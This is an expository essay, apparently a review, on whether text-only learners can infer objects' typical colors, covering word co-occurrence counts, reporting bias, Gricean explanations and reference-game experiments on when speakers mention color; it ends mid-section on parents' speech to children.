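# Learning the typical attributes of objects from text: word statistics, reporting bias and the color of cars

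## What it would mean to learn from text that cars are blue

A typical attribute of a category is a property that most of its members have, or that people expect them to have. Yellow is typical of bananas, and wings are typical of airplanes. People learn much of this by looking at bananas and airplanes. A computer system trained only on text has to learn about them from the words that appear near their names. Color is a convenient test of whether such a system can learn what is typical, because it is easy to measure and English has a short list of basic words for it.

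Most people agree that bananas are typically yellow, but *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that "green banana" was more common than "yellow banana" in Google's digitized books. A system that inferred typical colors directly from those counts would get bananas wrong. Suppose the same kind of system, after processing a lot of text, produces the sentence "cars are typically blue". Whether text could support that sentence depends on what the sentence means, and it can mean at least four things.

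### From word counts to a claim about cars

The learner in question works without labels: nobody gives it a list that pairs "car" with a color. It starts from co-occurrence, the appearance of two words together in a text collection, either side by side or within a set distance. The simplest procedure goes like this. Take the eleven basic color words of English (red, orange, yellow, green, blue, purple, pink, black, white, gray and brown) and count how often each one stands directly before "car". Then divide each count by the total for all eleven. Paik and colleagues do this for every object in their study. For blue cars the calculation is

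$$\text{share of blue} = \frac{n(\text{blue car})}{n(\text{red car}) + n(\text{orange car}) + \dots + n(\text{brown car})}$$

where $n$ is the number of times a phrase occurs in the collection, and the sum below the line runs over all eleven color words. With invented numbers: if a collection contains "blue car" 400 times, "red car" 300 times, "white car" 200 times and "black car" 100 times, and no other color before "car", then blue gets a share of 400/1,000, or 0.4.

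The division is harmless, but the last step causes a problem because it treats 0.4 as a description of cars, as if 40% of them were blue.

The count is also rough, because it misses "the car was blue" and includes "blue car seat". Paik and colleagues acknowledge that an exact count would need a program that works out the grammar of every sentence. A language model, a system that learns to predict missing or next words, doesn't keep a table of these counts. But if it tends to predict "blue" after "the car was", that tendency comes from the same kind of evidence.

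People take the last step because it often seems to work. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) describes the usual reasoning: the more often a claim turns up in text, the more likely it is to be true. In the paper's example, Knext, a program that extracts general claims from sentences, found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth, so the more frequent claim was the right one. But from the same texts, it extracted "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times. Those counts are a good guide to which organs people talk about, but a very poor guide to which organs people have.

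### Four readings of "typically"

Someone who asserts that cars are typically blue might mean any of these:

1. Blue is the commonest color: $P(\text{blue} \mid \text{car})$, the share of real cars that are blue, is higher than the figure for any other color.
2. Most cars are blue: $P(\text{blue} \mid \text{car}) > 1/2$.
3. Blue is commoner among cars than among other things: $P(\text{blue} \mid \text{car}) > P(\text{blue} \mid \text{other things})$.
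4. People expect a car to be blue: told only that a car is parked outside, they would guess blue.

Production figures show that blue is neither the most common car color nor the color of most cars. According to Axalta, a maker of car paint, 29% of vehicles built in 2025 were white, 23% black, 22% gray, 7% silver and 6% blue, which puts blue fifth. "Most cars are white" is also false, because white accounts for well under half.

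Blue does lead among the colors other than white, black, gray and silver, which the paint trade calls chromatic. Those four make up 81% of the total, and blue makes up roughly a third of the rest. BASF (2026), another paint maker with its own data on passenger cars, also ranks blue first among the chromatic colors, although it reports that blue lost a percentage point in 2025, while Axalta reports that it held steady. Somebody who thinks of white and gray as the absence of color might say "blue" for this reason.

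Car colors also vary by region. White leads in North America (31%) and South America (35%), and gray leads in Europe (26%). Blue reaches 10% in North America.

These figures are for new vehicles. Axalta works from automotive build data, according to a trade-press notice, PCI's *Axalta Releases 2025 Global Automotive Color Popularity Report* (2025). The cars on the road were built over many years, and BASF describes blue as a once dominant chromatic color that is declining every year, so blue's share on the road is perhaps somewhat above 6%. It would have to be almost five times as high to match white's share of new cars.

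The comparison with other things is harder to judge, because everything hangs on which other things. Blue is commoner among cars than among bananas and rarer among cars than among jeans. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, built a theory of stereotypes on this kind of comparison. They call a type $t$ representative of a group $G$ when the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(t \mid G)}{P(t \mid -G)}$$

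is high, where $-G$ is the comparison group. Their main example is the belief that Florida residents are elderly. Only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, and the largest share falls between 19 and 44. But the over-65 bracket is where Florida differs most from the United States as a whole, so old people come to mind first and get too much weight. Likewise for the red-haired Irish, who are about 10% of the Irish.

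The same formula applies to cars if we compare North American production with world production, as Bordalo and colleagues compare Florida with the whole country. The ratio of blue's share in North America to its share worldwide is 10/6, or about 1.7. For white, the ratio is 31/29, or about 1.1. In this technical sense, blue is more representative of North American cars than white is, even though white cars outnumber blue ones there three to one.

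That example also shows how a claim about contrast can turn into a claim about expectation. If Bordalo and colleagues are right, even people who know the true proportions recall a distorted version that exaggerates whatever sets the group apart. Production figures can't show what people expect of a car, so researchers have to ask them, as Paik and colleagues did for cars and 520 other objects.

### Leaving out "typically"

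The bare sentence "cars are blue" might look easier to learn. It is a generic, the linguists' term for a general statement without "all", "most" or "usually". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* explains that a generic carries no information about how many members of the kind have the property. People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about 1% of ticks do, and reject "humans are right-handed" although more than 90% of humans are. They also reject "books are paperbacks", though they accept "books are usually paperbacks". If 1% is enough for ticks, the 6% of cars that are blue may be enough for "cars are blue".

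Probably not. Two quantities account for a good part of people's judgments. Prevalence is how common the property is within the kind. Cue validity runs the other way: given something with the property, how likely is it to belong to the kind? Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, work with a rule that Ryu and colleagues fitted in 2022 to people's ratings of 64 such statements:

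$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01(P \times C)$$

Here $A$ is acceptability from −3 to +3, $P$ is prevalence from 0 to 100 as people judge it, and $C$ is cue validity from −3 to +3. If cue validity is neutral ($C = 0$), a statement needs a prevalence of about 45 before $A$ turns positive, which is not far from the "most cars" reading. With $P = 6$ for blue cars, which assumes that people judge the share correctly, $A$ is about −1.6, a rejection. For people to accept the statement at that prevalence, $C$ would have to exceed about 1.4, so blueness would have to be a fairly strong sign that something is a car. It's hard to see why it would be, except in a comparison chosen to make it so. This is a rough calculation, because the coefficients are rounded and nobody fitted them to car colors, but a prevalence of 6 is far below 45.

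Cue validity is a slippery measure, and it is not the same as the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{car} \mid \text{blue}) = \frac{P(\text{blue} \mid \text{car}) \, P(\text{car})}{P(\text{blue})}$$

so it depends on how many cars there are and on how many blue things there are of every sort. *The Language of Generalization* (2016) uses robins to bring out the weakness. Laying eggs separates robins from a great many animals, but so many other kinds lay eggs that an egg-laying animal is unlikely to be a robin. A low value can therefore mean that a property is widespread, or simply that the kind lacks it.

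Abassy and colleagues asked twelve language models the same questions and found that the models weigh prevalence against cue validity much as people do, though less clearly. This is somewhat encouraging for a learner that has only text.

People also distinguish attributes that belong to what a thing is, such as an airplane's wings, from attributes that are merely frequent, such as its passengers. Neither quantity captures this distinction. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, asked 84 people to rate statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and the claim that airplanes have wings *because they are airplanes* scored 2.6. The corresponding ratings for having passengers fell from 1.8 to 0.6. In six older language models, this difference largely disappeared once the researchers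 held prevalence constant. It was barely present in GPT-3.5 and clear in GPT-4. The comparison isn't quite fair to the older models, because the researchers measured the similarity of their internal representations but asked the two newer models directly. Even if every car happened to be blue, being cars would not be what made them blue. All four readings of "typically" require less than that, since they concern only how common blue is or how common people think it is.

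### World frequency, text frequency and belief

Three quantities are easy to confuse. World frequency is the share of real objects of a kind that have an attribute, such as 6% for blue among vehicles built in 2025. Text frequency is the share of mentions of an object's color, or another kind of attribute, that give a particular value, such as the invented 0.4 for "blue car". Human belief is the share of objects that people think have the attribute. Gordon and Van Durme distinguish all three, and they introduced the term reporting bias for the difference between how often people write about something and how often it is the case.

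"Bias" here means a distortion caused by what people leave out, not prejudice or error. Every writer who mentions a green banana may have been looking at one. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, people don't bother to mention a yellow pencil, but they do mention a blue one. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) make the same point about systems that learn only from text, which often states the unusual property and omits the obvious one.

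Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that more text would not help, at least by itself. They study captions, where people write "at the game today!" and don't count the 37 people in the photograph, and they point out that collecting more captions doesn't change this habit. A larger collection reduces the random error in an estimate of how often a phrase appears in text, but it doesn't change the gap between that frequency and how often the thing occurs in the world. With a trillion words, a learner could estimate very precisely how often people write "green banana" and still be wrong about how often bananas are green.

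What people believe can differ from both the phrase counts and the world. Beliefs about the color of bananas match the world, although the phrase counts do not, while beliefs about elderly Floridians are inaccurate. So it matters whether a researcher uses belief or the world as the standard of correctness. Researchers usually use belief, because nobody has counted the world's bananas by color. Paik and colleagues found that counting colors in photographs was impractical because lighting varies and image collections are skewed samples too. Cars are unusual because paint companies publish figures every year that are close to worldwide color frequencies.

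Cars also differ from bananas in having no fixed color. Paik and colleagues class them with shirts, as objects that could be any color. A learner that answers "yellow" for bananas has learned nearly all there is to learn about their color, but for cars it has to learn a distribution, in which white, black and gray are common and many other colors are each much less common. Even the most common color describes fewer than a third of new cars.

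Reporting bias should affect bananas and cars differently. Writers have little reason to say that a banana is yellow, because readers already assume it. Readers can't assume a car's color, so writers have a reason to mention it whatever it is, and text might then be a fairer sample of cars than of bananas. Writers may also mention a bright car more readily than a gray one. Assuming the 2025 figures are accurate, "blue car" would overtake "white car" only if writers stated the color of a blue car nearly five times as readily as that of a white one.

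### The fact and the look

Knowing that bananas are yellow is different from knowing what yellow looks like. A well-known thought experiment by Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, concerns the second kind of knowledge, or something close to it. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, which a highly intelligent octopus taps. The octopus knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it can predict one speaker's replies well enough to cut the cable and take that speaker's place. It can manage small talk, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope, and it couldn't pick out the object a word refers to from several in front of it. When the remaining speaker needs help against a bear, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system that learns only from the form of language,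 the marks or sounds themselves, cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and what speakers use them to convey.

On that view the octopus doesn't strictly know that bananas are yellow, since it doesn't understand any of the words. But it might still be able to complete "most bananas are" with "yellow", and do the same for a thousand other objects. The question about blue cars is about this ability, and Bender and Koller's argument doesn't settle whether the octopus would have it. The octopus would lack sight even if the messages in the cable mentioned every color in its true proportion. The banana counts are skewed for a different reason, which is that the people who wrote the books could see the yellow but didn't mention it.

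## How the gap between what is said and what is true arises, and when it can be undone

The usual explanation for why text rarely calls bananas yellow comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treated talk as a cooperative activity and listed maxims that speakers can expect each other to follow. His maxim of quantity says "Make your contribution as informative as is required", and no more informative than that. He gave the example of someone mending a car who needs four screws and expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Readers already assume that a banana is yellow, so the word "yellow" gives them more information than they need, while "green" tells them something they would not have assumed.

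Grice had doubts about the half that forbids saying too much. Extra information might only waste time, without being uncooperative. His answer was that it can also mislead, because hearers may look for a point in it. If someone mentions eating a yellow banana, they may wonder whether the others were green. He also suspected that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", would have the same effect. If the extra word only wastes a little time, writers have little reason to avoid "yellow banana".

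Gordon and Van Durme attribute reporting bias to this maxim and to the pressure to be interesting. People report what they care about even when it is unsurprising, such as the homes lost in a forest fire, and leave out unusual facts that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's left arm. So a writer may leave out a car's color because readers can guess it or because nobody cares about it. What people report also varies by genre.

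### Text frequency as a product

For the phrase "blue car" to appear, the car has to be blue and the writer has to say so. The text frequency of color $c$ for object $o$ is therefore proportional to a product:

$$t(c \mid o) = \frac{p(c \mid o)\, m(c, o)}{\sum_{c'} p(c' \mid o)\, m(c', o)}$$

Here $p$ is the world frequency, $m$ is the mention rate (the probability that a writer states the color, given that the object has it), and the sum runs over the colors. The formula assumes that writers tell the truth and that a car's color doesn't affect whether they write about it. The second assumption would fail if, for example, novelists preferred to write about red sports cars.

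Dividing the expression for blue by the one for white, with the 2025 production shares, gives

$$\frac{t(\text{blue} \mid \text{car})}{t(\text{white} \mid \text{car})} = \frac{0.06}{0.29} \times \frac{m(\text{blue}, \text{car})}{m(\text{white}, \text{car})}$$

So the factor of nearly five that "blue car" needs to overtake "white car" is 0.29/0.06, or about 4.8.

The formula allows a factor of 4.8, and mention rates can differ by much more than that. Gordon and Van Durme compared American crash statistics for 2006 with phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. There were 4,341,688 car crashes and 83 plane crashes. Phrases like "car crash" and "car accident" occurred about 1.75 million times, and the corresponding phrases for planes about 604,000 times. That is 0.4 mentions per car crash and some 7,300 per plane crash, a difference of about 18,000 times. The calculation is crude,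 since the web text also covers other years and countries, and a famous crash gets mentioned many times. People also have more reason to write about a deadly plane crash than about the color of a car. Car crashes were still mentioned more often overall, because there were 52,000 times as many of them.

### Different worlds, identical text

Suppose the phrases "blue car" and "white car" are equally common in some collection of text. The table gives two worlds that would produce this result. In each, writers mention 10,000 cars, 3,500 of which are white or blue.

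| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| White cars | 2,900 | 1,750 |
| Blue cars | 600 | 1,750 |
| Mention rate for white | 6% | 9.94% |
| Mention rate for blue | 29% | 9.94% |
| "White car" in the text | 174 | 174 |
| "Blue car" in the text | 174 | 174 |
| White or blue cars that writers call just "car" | 3,152 | 3,152 |

In world A, car colors have the production shares of 2025, and writers are more likely to mention a car's color if it is blue than if it is white. In world B, blue and white cars are equally common, and writers treat the two colors alike. The color counts in the two worlds' texts are the same, including the count of cars with no stated color, so nobody could tell from the counts which world the text came from.

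The same construction works for any object and any number of colors. Let $s_c$ be the share of all mentions of the object that state color $c$. The learner can observe $s_c$, and by the argument above $s_c = p_c m_c$. Now pick a different set of world frequencies $p'_c$ and give the writers mention rates of

$$m'_c = \frac{s_c}{p'_c}$$

The new world produces the same counts. The only restriction is that a mention rate can't exceed 1, so $p'_c$ must be at least $s_c$. In the table, writers state "blue" in 1.74% of mentions, so at least 1.74% of the cars are blue. The upper limit is the share left after subtracting the cars that writers described as another color. If white is the only other color they state, that limit is above 98%.

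Truthful text establishes a minimum for each color, but that minimum is very low for objects whose color people rarely state. Learning more requires either a different kind of text or an assumption about the writers.

### Assumptions that break the tie

One candidate is a known link between how surprising a color is and how often writers mention it. Suppose, for illustration, that the mention rate is proportional to the information the color word carries, $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the color's share of cars. White carries 1.8 bits and blue 4.1, so writers would mention the color of a blue car about 2.3 times as often as that of a white car. White cars are 4.8 times as common as blue ones, so "white car" would still appear about twice as often as "blue car".

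Under this rule, text frequency is proportional to $p \log(1/p)$, which rises with $p$ until $p$ reaches about 37% and then falls. No car color comes near 37%, so the text would rank car colors correctly. But if 90% of bananas are yellow and 7% are green, "green banana" would appear about twice as often as "yellow banana".

Some evidence supports this pattern. Paik and colleagues found that phrase counts follow people's color estimates more closely for multi-color and any-color objects than for single-color ones on every measure except top-1 accuracy. That measure records whether the most frequent color in the text is also the one people rate most frequent. The exception is awkward for the rule, which is mainly a prediction about which color ranks first.

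Even a learner that knew the rule could be left with two possible answers. Suppose all eleven basic colors appeared equally often with "car". The cars might be evenly divided among the colors, or about 99.95% of them might be one color, so obvious that writers hardly ever stated it, while the other ten colors shared the rest. To tell these cases apart, the learner would have to look at how often writers state any color at all. Under the rule, they would do so far less often in the second case.

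General statements avoid the problem because they describe the category rather than one car. A learner that understood and trusted Axalta's report that 29% of new vehicles are white would not need mention rates. But a learner that only counts neighboring words would record the sentence as one more co-occurrence of "white" and "vehicles", with no more weight than a line from a novel. Grice's maxim applies to general statements too, because adults seldom need to tell each other that bananas are yellow. Textbooks and other teaching texts are more likely to state such facts outright, and some ordinary sentence patterns reveal what their writers take for granted.

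A learner can also correct its counts using a related category whose true colors are known. Suppose the ratio of "blue truck" to "white truck" in text is three times the actual ratio of blue trucks to white trucks. If people write about trucks and cars in the same way, the learner can divide its count for "blue car" by three before comparing it with its count for "white car". The correction depends on that similarity. How often people mention that a car is yellow, for instance, would be a bad guide to how often they mention that a banana is.

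Gordon and Van Durme describe a coarser version of this idea, which has been around for some time. In later work on Knext, the program that extracted so few claims about spleens, a general pattern takes precedence over the counts: if something is a body part, nearly every member of the class has one, however rarely anyone says so. Possessions follow no such pattern, so the distortion remains. Colors seem more like possessions in this respect. A learner may be able to assume safely that a kind of fruit has a usual color when ripe, but it can't infer which color from that assumption.

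Photographs break the tie more directly. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) trains an image-labeling model that uses a hidden variable to separate what is in a picture from what people label in it, as $p$ is separated from $m$. The model classified and captioned images better than earlier work, and in an initial inspection its predictions fitted psychologists' finding that people notice typical properties but don't mention them. Unlike text, the pixels provide evidence about the banana that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to mention its color.

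### Learning the rules and the omissions together

Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues (2011), in *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, built a system to work out from the text of news stories alone both what is true and what writers leave out. A football writer may name the winner and the away team and leave readers to work out the loser and the home team. A writer describing an "Egyptian-born Canadian" states the citizenship because readers would otherwise infer that the man was Egyptian. Sorower and colleagues think the writer is trying not to mislead by omission, which they treat as a corollary of Grice's maxim of truthfulness.

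Their system represents a fact and the mention of that fact separately. For every candidate rule "if $P$ then $Q$", such as "if one team lost, the other won", it adds rules about what writers do:

1. If a fact is true, a writer may mention it. This holds only weakly.
2. If a writer mentions a fact, it is true.
3. If a writer mentions $P$, and $Q$ is true and follows from it, the writer leaves $Q$ out.
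4. If a writer mentions $P$, and readers would wrongly infer $Q$, the writer states what is true instead.

Each rule carries a weight, which acts as the cost of breaking it. The probability of a complete state of affairs, including the facts and the mentions, is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_j w_j \, n_j\Big)$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$ and $n_j$ is the number of cases that satisfy it. This formalism, Markov logic, tolerates rules that conflict.

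The system first lists possible rules and keeps those for which writers most often mention the conclusion when they have mentioned the conditions. It then uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between filling in the unmentioned facts using the current weights and adjusting the weights to fit the completed data. A few rounds are enough, and the weights of useless rules shrink toward zero. The comparison system uses a similar procedure but assumes that facts are missing at random, meaning that whether a writer omits a fact does not depend on what the fact is.

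Sorower and colleagues first tested the system on artificial reports, made by deleting facts from a database of professional football games. In the hardest condition, the training reports contained 42% of the facts, and none was complete. The system still fully reconstructed 41% of the test games from equally sparse reports and got 85% of the individual facts right. It also learned that the home team always wins, which is false but a reasonable guess.

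On real news, the system with the Gricean rules completed every test game that correct rules could complete, while the comparison system completed half of them. After cleaning, the training data contained 56 distinct games, and the test set contained 55 games from the 2010 season. The omissions were clearly not random. Exactly one of the winner and the loser was named in 98.2% of the test reports, where random omission predicts 47.9%. Only 19.6% named exactly one of the home and away teams, against a prediction of 34.5%, because most reports named neither. Lack of interest might explain this, but the maxim of quantity doesn't.

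The closest parallel to the banana example is a set of 41 stories about ships hijacked off Somalia. Sixteen stories name both the owner's country and the flag country, and the two differ in 14 of them. Based on those 16 stories alone, seven in eight ships sailed under a foreign flag. But if the other 25 stories named only one country because the two were the same, the share falls to 14 in 41, or about a third. The Gricean system assigned a probability of 1.000 to the missing country being the same as the stated one, while the comparison system assigned about 0.5.

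A probability of 1.000 seems too high. The paper describes no check of the unmentioned flags against a shipping register, and some reporters may not have known the flag or cared about it. In the experiment on birthplace and citizenship, only six articles gave both facts, and four of them gave the same country twice, which violates the maxim. Still, the correction goes in a sensible direction, the one needed to learn the color of bananas from text.

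Sorower and colleagues assume that readers infer a default and that writers mention the exceptions, but this assumption doesn't carry over to color as it stands. Suppose that in 10,000 mentions of bananas, writers say "green" 60 times, "yellow" 40 times and nothing about color the remaining 9,900 times. If the default is yellow, then 99.4% of the bananas are yellow, and writers mention it for 0.4% of those. If the default is green, then 99.6% are green, and writers mention it for 0.6% of those. Both accounts fit the counts exactly. The assumption narrows the possibilities to two but doesn't determine which is right, although a single trusted sentence like "bananas are yellow" would.

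The ship stories don't raise this difficulty because the rule supplies the default, which is that a ship flies the flag of the country that owns it. The word "banana" doesn't supply a color in that way. Cars have no default color, and a mention of a car without a color is not evidence that it is white. Gordon and Van Durme accordingly describe this line of research as addressing only the part of reporting bias where mentioning one attribute makes another unnecessary. Sorower and colleagues suggest that their framework could also include a preference for mentioning unlikely events, which cars would require, but they didn't test this.

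### Entailment in an ideal language model

A stronger theoretical result concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so people rarely say the first and then the second. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) based a theorem on this observation in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*.

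They model a Gricean speaker, who has already said $x$ and knows that the world is in state $w$. The probability that this speaker says $y$ next is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\alpha\, I(y \mid x; w) - c(y)\big)$$

where $I$ is the information $y$ adds for the listener, $c(y)$ is the cost of saying it, and $\alpha$ sets how much information counts. If $x$ entails $y$, then $I$ is zero and only the cost remains. The same is true when the speaker says $y$ and then repeats it. So when $x$ entails $y$, the following equation holds:

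$$\frac{p(x\,y)}{p(x\ \text{end})} = \frac{p(y\,y)}{p(y\ \text{end})}$$

Each side of the equation compares the probability of continuing with $y$ to the probability of ending the text there. The two sides are equal when $y$ is exactly as redundant after $x$ as it is after $y$ itself. All four probabilities are probabilities of texts, so anyone with a perfect model of the text could test for entailment without knowing what any of the words mean.

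The theorem also included the converse, that the equation holds only when $x$ entails $y$. That part needed an erratum, because the equation can also hold when $y$ nearly contradicts $x$.

Applying the test with raw counts would take an impractical amount of text. The paper estimates that it would need about $10^{10}$ training sentences to work on four-word sentences, roughly what the language model GPT-3 learned from, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. In a toy language with seven utterances and three possible states of the world, a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two separated entailed pairs from other pairs better than raw counts did. Colors don't have this problem, because "blue car" is a short, common phrase whose frequency is easy to estimate.

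Colors have no all-or-nothing relation for the theorem's test to detect. "This is a banana" doesn't entail "this is yellow", because some bananas are green, and that is true whether 90% of bananas are yellow or 10%. The theorem requires every state of the world to have a probability above zero but doesn't otherwise restrict the probabilities, so its test would give the same result in both cases.

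In a more general theorem, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that text determines a relation between meanings exactly when any difference in that relation changes the probability of some text. They expect any reasonable account of human speakers to meet this condition, though the proof gives no method for extracting the relation. The same reasoning applies to world frequencies, which text can determine only if different worlds lead to different texts. Worlds A and B meet this condition when the mention rates are fixed, but not when they are free to vary. With World A's mention rates, World B would produce "blue car" about 508 times and "white car" 105 times, so the counts would distinguish the two worlds.

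That makes it important to have the right account of speakers, and the Gricean one turned out to be wrong. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the entailment test to real language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using sentence pairs that crowd workers had written for entailment benchmarks. The test score separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance, though far from perfectly, and did so better in better models. But entailed sentences got higher scores on these benchmarks, while the theory predicts lower ones. Only some constructions, such as sentences built on "and" and "or", followed the original prediction.

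Merrill and colleagues searched books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers for sentences that the five sentences before them already entailed. They kept only the cases on which two automatic classifiers agreed, then removed the mistakes by hand. The share of such sentences was lowest in Wikipedia, at 0.24% of the text, and highest in one of the news collections, at 1.88%. They estimated that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. About 44% of the cases they examined were repetitions, such as a reviewer complaining of a lemon in a beer and then adding that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

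The reversal doesn't seem to come from people repeating themselves in case they are misheard, because a version of the test that corrects for this was also reversed. Merrill and colleagues think a better candidate is that people explain themselves, giving their reasons and then stating a conclusion that follows from them. They don't rule out that the language models' probability estimates are wrong.

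These results concern redundant sentences rather than redundant adjectives, so they can't be used to estimate how often writers call bananas yellow. They do show how a reasonable assumption about writers can fail. Anyone who had relied on the theory to infer entailment from these models would have got most of the answers backwards, and the researchers could see the error only because people had already labeled the sentence pairs.

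## Experiments on when people mention an object's color

If a writer leaves out a banana's color, nobody can look it up. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the objects and knows their colors, so he or she can measure the mention rate directly, as the share of speakers who say "the yellow banana" rather than "the banana".

These experiments usually use a reference game, in which a speaker and a listener see the same objects in different arrangements. A border on the speaker's screen marks one object, and the speaker has to describe it so that the listener can pick it out. In most of these experiments, the marked object is the only one of its kind on the screen. If it is a banana, for example, "the banana" is enough to identify it, and a color word is redundant.

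### Red tomatoes and blue peppers

For *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, Westerbeek, Koolen and Maes (2015) edited photographs of 14 objects, mostly fruit and vegetables, so that each came in three colors. A separate group rated how characteristic each color was of the object, from 0 to 100. A blue bell pepper scored 2, a yellow apple 58 and a red tomato 97. Forty Dutch speakers described the 42 pictures, each shown among five other objects. The less typical an object's color was, the more speakers tended to mention it, with a correlation of −0.86 between the typicality score and the share of speakers who mentioned the color. Visual prominence doesn't seem to explain this, because a program that estimates how much an object stands out from its surroundings gave the odd-colored objects no higher scores than the others.

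A second experiment had 31 speakers and 16 objects, including some with complicated shapes, such as a lobster. Speakers mentioned the color of 75.3% of the atypically colored objects and 14.3% of the typically colored ones. No speaker mentioned typical colors more often than atypical ones, but only three mentioned every atypical color and no typical one.

The ratio of those two rates is about 5.3, slightly more than the factor of 4.8 needed for "blue car" to become more frequent than "white car". But the 75.3% comes from objects that scored below 11 out of 100 for typicality, and blue is an ordinary color for a car.

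If 90% of bananas are yellow and 7% are green, "green banana" will be more common in text than "yellow banana" only if writers mention the color of a green banana about 13 times as often as that of a yellow one. A ratio of 5.3 would be too small. But the averages hide large differences between objects. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) summarizes earlier experiments as finding that speakers never say "yellow banana" when there is no other banana around, sometimes say "brown banana", and almost always say "blue banana". If the rate for yellow is close to zero, even a modest rate for green could be 13 times as high.

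Degen and colleagues ran their own game online with 61 pairs of people in the United States, who typed their messages. It used seven foods in three colors each, such as a yellow, a brown and a blue banana, and produced 1,827 usable descriptions. Again, the more typical the object, the less often speakers mentioned its color, even when the listener needed the color to identify it. With a second banana on the screen, speakers sometimes still typed just "banana" for the yellow one, presumably trusting the listener to assume the usual color, but they never did this for a blue one.

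### How a redundant word can help the listener

To explain these choices, Degen and colleagues use a model in which the probability that a speaker chooses description $u$ for object $o$ is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\beta_i \ln P_L(o \mid u) - \beta_c\, c(u)\big)$$

Here $P_L(o \mid u)$ is the probability that a listener who hears $u$ picks $o$, $c(u)$ is the penalty for saying $u$, and the two $\beta$s weight these terms. The model lets words fit objects to different degrees. If words were only true or false of objects, "banana" would single out the only banana on the screen whatever its color, and adding "blue" would not help the listener. In one illustration, "banana" fits a yellow banana at 0.9, a brown one at 0.35 and a blue one at 0.1, while the description with the right color always fits at 0.99. Adding the color therefore helps little with the yellow banana and a lot with the blue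 one. With these invented values, the model's speakers state the color of 5% of yellow bananas, 71% of brown ones and 96% of blue ones.

To test the model, Degen and colleagues asked other people to rate how typical each picture was of each description. "Banana" averaged 0.98 for the yellow banana, 0.66 for the brown and 0.42 for the blue. With these ratings and a few fitted parameters, the model's predictions correlated 0.94 with what speakers typed. The best version of the model had no penalty for extra words. On this account, people leave out "yellow" because it doesn't help the listener, and saving effort matters little.

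### Clothes, cars and triangles

Surprise can't be the only reason people mention an object's color, because they often mention colors that aren't surprising. Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *How Redundant Are Redundant Color Adjectives?*, asked 39 English speakers and 39 Spanish speakers to request clothes for a paper doll. Each request was for one of four different garments, so naming the garment, as in "the dress", was always enough. When the four garments had different colors, English speakers added the color 95% of the time and Spanish speakers 59%. In a matching task with geometrical figures, the rates were 46% and 14%.

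Dresses and triangles can both be any color, so neither's color is more predictable. Rubio-Fernández's explanation is that color matters more for clothes because people choose and match them by color. Speakers also seem to mention color partly out of habit. When all four garments were the same color, so that naming it couldn't help anyone find the right one, English speakers still mentioned it 37% of the time, but they never did so for geometric figures that were all the same color.

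The difference between the languages may come from word order. An English listener hears "blue" before "dress" and can start looking for something blue, while a Spanish listener hears the color last and may already have found the dress.

A second experiment, with 29 Spanish speakers, shows that these rates can change with the instructions. Given ordinary instructions, speakers never mentioned typical colors, such as a dog's brown. They mentioned the colors of things that vary, such as toasters, 6% of the time and atypical colors, such as a banana's pink, 14% of the time. Rubio-Fernández gave about half of the participants an extra paragraph falsely warning that earlier speakers had caused confusion by being ambiguous. The warning's example was about the sizes of two boxes, not color. This group still never mentioned typical colors, but they mentioned variable colors 16% of the time and atypical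 colors 67% of the time. So the mention rate $m(c, o)$ in the formula for text frequency depends on whether speakers think they might cause confusion, as well as on the color and the object.

Rubio-Fernández lists both cars and clothes as things whose color matters, and cites "red sports car" as a familiar phrase. According to Westerbeek and colleagues, speakers in an experiment Julie Sedivy published in 2003 mentioned color roughly 30% less often for objects like yellow bananas than for objects like yellow cars. This supports the suggestion that text represents the colors of cars more accurately than those of bananas.

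None of these experiments compares a blue car with a white one, which is the comparison the factor of 4.8 describes. If speakers treated cars like the paper clothes and stated the color of a white car 95% of the time, the rate for blue could be at most 1.05 times as high, and "white car" would still appear far more often than "blue car". A large ratio is possible only where people usually leave the color out, as they do in most writing.

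### What parents tell children

A one-year-old may not know that bananas are yellow, so parents have a reason to say it. In *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical*, Bergey, Morris and Yurovsky (2020) checked whether parents do, using home recordings of 64 Chicago-area families. Each family was recorded for 90 minutes every four months, from when the child was 14 months old until 58 months. The researchers extracted 1,901 combinations of a concrete adjective and a concrete noun, such as "wooden shoe" and "red onion", from about 640,000 parental utterances. They then asked people online questions like "How common is it for a cow to be a brown cow?", with answers from 1 (never) to 7 (always).

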